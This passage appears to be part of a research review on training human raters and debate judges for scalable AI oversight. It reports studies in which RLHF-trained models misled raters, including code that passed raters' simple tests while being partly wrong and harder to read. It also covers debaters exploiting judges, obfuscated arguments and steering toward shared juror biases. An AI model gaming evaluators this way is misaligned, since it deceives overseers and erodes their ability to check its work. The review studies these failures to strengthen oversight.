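A 1994 meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt found that the method improved raters' accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater Training Revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) used a much larger sample and found an average gain of 0.50, which means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters. "Accuracy" here mostly means closeness to experts' ratings, so the result is encouraging for AI outputs that experts can assess reliably, but provides little evidence about other outputs.

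Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether training raters to follow a rule also improves what an AI system learns from them. Participants watched pairs of short journeys by a vehicle that earned or lost points as it moved across a grid, and chose the journey they preferred. RLHF algorithms assume that people make such choices by some rule, and the researchers taught two such rules. Under the "partial return" rule, people should prefer the journey that has collected more points so far. Under the "regret" rule, they should prefer the journey that departs less from the best possible decisions, even if it has collected fewer points so far.

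The experiment randomly assigned people to learn one of the two rules or neither, with ten people in each group. Trainees learned to calculate the quantity their rule used, studied a worked example and practised with feedback. Everyone then judged 50 pairs. Both trained groups followed their rule more closely than the untrained group did, and the differences were statistically significant.

Those tests compared individual choices rather than people, so they probably overstate the certainty. Each person made 50 choices, and if those choices have the correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier for debate judges, 500 choices carry about as much information as 145 independent ones. The researchers also replaced participants who had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, so the results apply to people who could follow the lesson.

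Following the rule didn't always produce a better AI system. The researchers used people's choices to train reward functions, the part of an RLHF system that scores behaviour. Data from people who had learned the regret rule led to near-optimal driving more often than data from untrained people. Data from people who had learned the partial return rule led to comparatively bad results, even though those people had followed the rule as taught.

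In another experiment, people learned a rule on the vehicle task and then judged a spaceship's journeys in a new setting with different rewards. The partial return rule carried over, but the regret rule did not. People in the regret group reported more trouble focusing and following the rule, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a new setting tired them. The regret rule also requires people to understand the new setting well enough to work out the best possible decision, while the partial return rule only requires them to add up points.

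## Does training protect judges against persuasive but wrong arguments?

Unlike most forecasters and raters, a debate judge has to resist arguments designed to mislead. No team studying AI debate has tested training for this, but other researchers have tested courses on bias, fake news and lies. These courses often make people less likely to accept false claims, but some also make them less likely to accept true ones.

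### Sounding right without being right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. They trained small models to answer questions about stories or to write programs. Human raters then had three minutes to judge an answer, while able to read the story, or ten minutes to judge a program.

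RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but raters approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Raters accepted 65% of wrong answers in one version of the story task, up from 41%, and 70% in the other, up from 47%.

The programming task shows how a model can be trained to exploit the way people check its work. Raters typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the raters' own tests and were harder to read.

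*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, identifies serious faults in this experiment. During training, the model was given only the start of each story, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model, which stood in for human raters, received none of the story. Training could therefore reward arguments for being plausible but had almost no way to reward them for being correct.

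Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one version of the story task and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, but in the original it had ended at about 50%. They didn't repeat the tests with human raters, and they agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

The original raters did accept more wrong answers, so the experiment still shows that people miss well-presented errors when they have little time. It is much weaker evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such errors. But in both the faulty set-up and the situation debate is meant for, whoever gives the reward can't check the answer, so a model can get more reward by sounding right.

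### Rhetoric inside a debate

Liu and colleagues tested whether misleading rhetoric still works when an opponent can reply. Their 369 participants each read one debate about a detective story, in which one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four techniques: anchoring the judge on an early claim, logical fallacies, jargon or length. The honest side used the technique in half of these debates, so the researchers could separate the effect of the technique from the effect of being right.

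The techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. Typical rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction.

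Every participant first did a practice round with immediate feedback. They could still be persuaded by wrong arguments afterward, but we can't tell whether the practice helped, because no group skipped it. A single round probably teaches people how to do the task more than how to resist rhetoric.

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed bias and on which side. Only 30% identified the manipulated side. These people had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

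This doesn't show that teaching judges to recognise the techniques would improve their verdicts. Judges answered the question about manipulation after giving their verdicts, and people who have just rejected a side may be readier to call it manipulative. Those who noticed the manipulation may also have been more careful readers to begin with. Even if recognising manipulation did cause judges to reject the manipulative side, it wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate, because that side was right in half of the manipulated debates.

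Participants who explained their verdict by referring to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. This is also a correlation, and they may simply have been better detectives. But it suggests that teaching judges which evidence to look for could improve accuracy, even though teaching them what to distrust might not.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

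Suppose a judge accepts 80% of true claims and 50% of false ones. After a course on manipulation, the judge accepts 65% of true claims and 35% of false ones. On an even mix of true and false claims, the judge is right 65% of the time both before and after the course, because the judge rejects more true claims as well as more false ones. The course would seem to have worked if we looked only at the false claims.

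The judge has become more suspicious without getting better at discrimination, which is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Whether suspicion pays depends on the mix of claims:

| Share of claims that are true | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 65% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 74% | 65% |

A test made up mostly of false claims will therefore make suspicion look like skill.

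Researchers can measure discrimination separately with a method from signal detection theory, the study of decisions under uncertainty. People rate claims on a scale, and their score is how often a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Someone who is guessing scores 50% and a perfect judge scores 100%. Lowering every rating by the same amount doesn't change the score.

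The difference between being more suspicious and being better at spotting wrong arguments matters even more in a debate, because the judge has to pick a winner. A judge who becomes equally suspicious of both debaters will give the same verdicts as before. Suspicion can change what a model learns when raters accept or reject single outputs, but in a debate the honest side benefits only if the judge gets better at telling right arguments from wrong ones.

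### Games that teach manipulation techniques

*Bad News* is an online game that teaches people six techniques for spreading misinformation, in the hope that players will recognise these techniques later. Basol and colleagues (2020) had 198 people rate news posts before and after playing either *Bad News* or Tetris. Trust in false posts fell more among the *Bad News* players, and Basol and colleagues concluded that the game helps people spot misinformation. But 18 of the 21 posts were false, and the analysis left out the three true ones.

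*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) included the true posts that had been left out. The *Bad News* players' discrimination score went from 73% to 75% and the Tetris players' from 70% to 71%, and neither change was statistically significant. However, the *Bad News* players became less trusting of both true and false posts.

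An earlier study of the game found slightly better discrimination, but its true items were famous facts, such as Donald Trump wanting to build a wall on the Mexican border. Players already rated these items 6.1 out of 7 on average, and a game was unlikely to make players doubt them. Higham warns that comparing average ratings of true and false items can wrongly suggest better discrimination, because the result depends on how people use the rating scale.

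Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, ran four replications with 353 students, using more true posts than the original studies. Among students who played *Bad News*, belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true posts fell by 0.51, and the players didn't get better at telling true posts from false ones.

The side that finds a benefit has the larger dataset. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that inoculation games and videos helped people tell reliable news from misinformation without making them more suspicious in general. One of the team, Sander van der Linden, helped develop *Bad News*. *Re-examining the bad news game*, which used Indian headlines, again found no improvement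 in discrimination and called the gains in two more favourable studies negligible.

Most of these results are consistent with a small improvement, but a large one looks unlikely. In the reanalysis of Basol and colleagues' data, the estimated gain among *Bad News* players was 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.29. An experiment of that size can easily miss a benefit that shows up across 37,000 people.

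The effect may also fade. In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Maertens and colleagues (2021) found that players still distrusted false news three months later if the researchers tested them regularly. Without regular testing, the effect was no longer significant after two months.

### Courses on bias and lie detection

Training against specific biases has larger and longer-lasting effects. In *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), people played a computer game or watched a video about biases such as confirmation bias and anchoring. The games reduced the biases by at least 32% immediately afterward and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced them by at least 19% both times. The games may have worked better because they included practice and personal feedback.

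*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether debiasing training still improves decisions when nothing reminds people of it. In the study, 290 graduate students worked through a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The course timetable determined whether they had the training before or after the case. Those trained before the case were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis.

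This is encouraging for debate, since confirmation bias could stop a judge from accepting a correction. But the better answer in such a case is also the more cautious one, so greater caution alone could explain the students' improvement. Their written explanations suggest they did test the hypothesis less one-sidedly. A stricter test would add cases where the initial hypothesis is correct.

Courses on lie detection also have a modest effect. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) pooled 30 studies with control groups and found that training raised accuracy by an average of 0.33 standard deviations, so the average trained person did better than about 63% of untrained people. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, people improved at recognising lies (0.42) and hardly changed at recognising truths (0.06). This suggests that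 the courses did more than increase suspicion, which would have made people worse at recognising truths.

Training people to detect lies from what speakers say worked better than training them to use body language or tone of voice, which is encouraging for judges who read transcripts. However, the liars in these studies were human, so the results may not apply to AI debaters.

### Considering both answers

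Debiasing courses often teach people to consider why the opposite might be true, which a debate makes judges do by design. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of debate with 192 people, who answered questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban with help from GPT-3.5. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it.

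People who read both arguments were more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance. Overall, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. They moved less towards the model's answer, but this looks more like lower trust in the model than better judgment. The study found no evidence that they had become better at recognising when the model was wrong, and their stated probabilities were less accurate.

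Everyone in the study had also received advice on questioning the model, such as asking for specific facts first and testing each answer separately. Some used it well. In 40 of the 72 conversations where a participant got the right answer although the model's own answer was wrong, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced together information from several questions, or both. Overall, though, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone.

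In a second study, participants checked longer answers from GPT-4 by searching online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. One group got research guidance from GPT-4 but did no better overall. Telling judges to do their own research could therefore backfire unless they also learn to look for evidence against the answer.

### Debaters adapt to trained judges

All of these studies test people against a fixed set of false claims or arguments, whereas debaters would adapt to whatever weaknesses the judges still had after training. Liu and colleagues' estimates, though imprecise, illustrate the problem. Length was the most effective of the four techniques, with a shift of 11.1 points. If a course made judges completely immune to length, and debaters used the four techniques equally often, the average shift would fall from about 8.7 points to 5.9. But a debater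 who always used the most effective technique would switch to anchoring, which has a shift of 9.2 points, and lose less than 2 points.

Carro and colleagues cite two recent experiments with differing results. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker AI model as the judge. The debaters' mathematical reasoning improved, but they also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training reduced such exploitation compared with standard training on AI feedback. Neither result shows what would happen with trained human judges.

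Some misleading arguments would fool even a judge with no biases. *Debate Update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument from many plausible steps. At least one step is wrong, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, correct argument.

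If a persuasive but wrong argument has 100 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check five, the judge has a 5% chance of finding the mistake. A course that doubled the judge's speed would raise this to only 10%. Rejecting all long arguments wouldn't help either, since some true conclusions need them.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose changing the rules of debate instead. One AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then has to challenge one of those probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. The estimator can doubt an argument without having to find the exact mistake. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent. One assumption,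 that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities, won't hold for every question.

### Juries and rules that tolerate errors

If Irving and Askell are right about a threshold in judging ability, training only has to lift judges above it, not remove every weakness. Juries could correct some of the remaining errors, but only if the jurors don't all make the same ones. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can steer a debate towards a judge's blind spots, and that a jury whose members share a bias can amplify it.

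Take seven jurors who are each right 85% of the time on most questions, but only 30% of the time on questions that trigger a bias they all share. If they otherwise err independently, a majority vote has these results:

| Type of question | One juror is right | Majority of seven is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 99% |
| Shared bias, before training | 30% | 13% |
| Shared bias, after training | 60% | 71% |

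If a fifth of the questions trigger the bias, the untrained jury is right about 82% of the time overall, compared with 74% for one juror. But a debater who steers towards the shared bias will win more often against the jury than against one juror. Training that raises each juror's accuracy above 50% on the questions that trigger the bias would make the jury more accurate than one juror on those questions too. Giving every juror the same course could also teach them all the same new mistakes, though.

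Carro and colleagues found some support for this in panels of AI judges. Panels of seven copies of the same model didn't become more accurate after discussing a debate (51% before and 48% after), while panels of different models improved from 58% to 64%. Judges in the minority gave up correct beliefs more often than false ones in the identical panels, but the reverse was true in the mixed panels. The mixed panels also had different personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models. With human judges, weighted voting was the most accurate method, and discussion added nothing.

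Developers could also design debate rules that work despite some systematic human errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) starts by assuming that people answer at most a small fraction of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may change the human answers to a small fraction of questions however he likes. If Alice still wins, her argument doesn't depend on people having been right about any particular small set of questions.

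In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the fraction of wrong answers when the true answers are unknown. Dai also worried that Bob could use his allowance on the few answers that matter to the claim, so that Alice would lose even when she was right. Irving replied that in some cases, teams of experts with more time could provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise Bob's allowance until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly, which Irving admitted "isn't amazing".

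Irving also points out that trained debaters may ask people very different questions from the ones they normally answer. People could be wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions, but debaters could learn to ask mostly from that 1%. A course built on ordinary questions could miss those questions too, so judges would also need to practise on debates between systems that have already learned to win.
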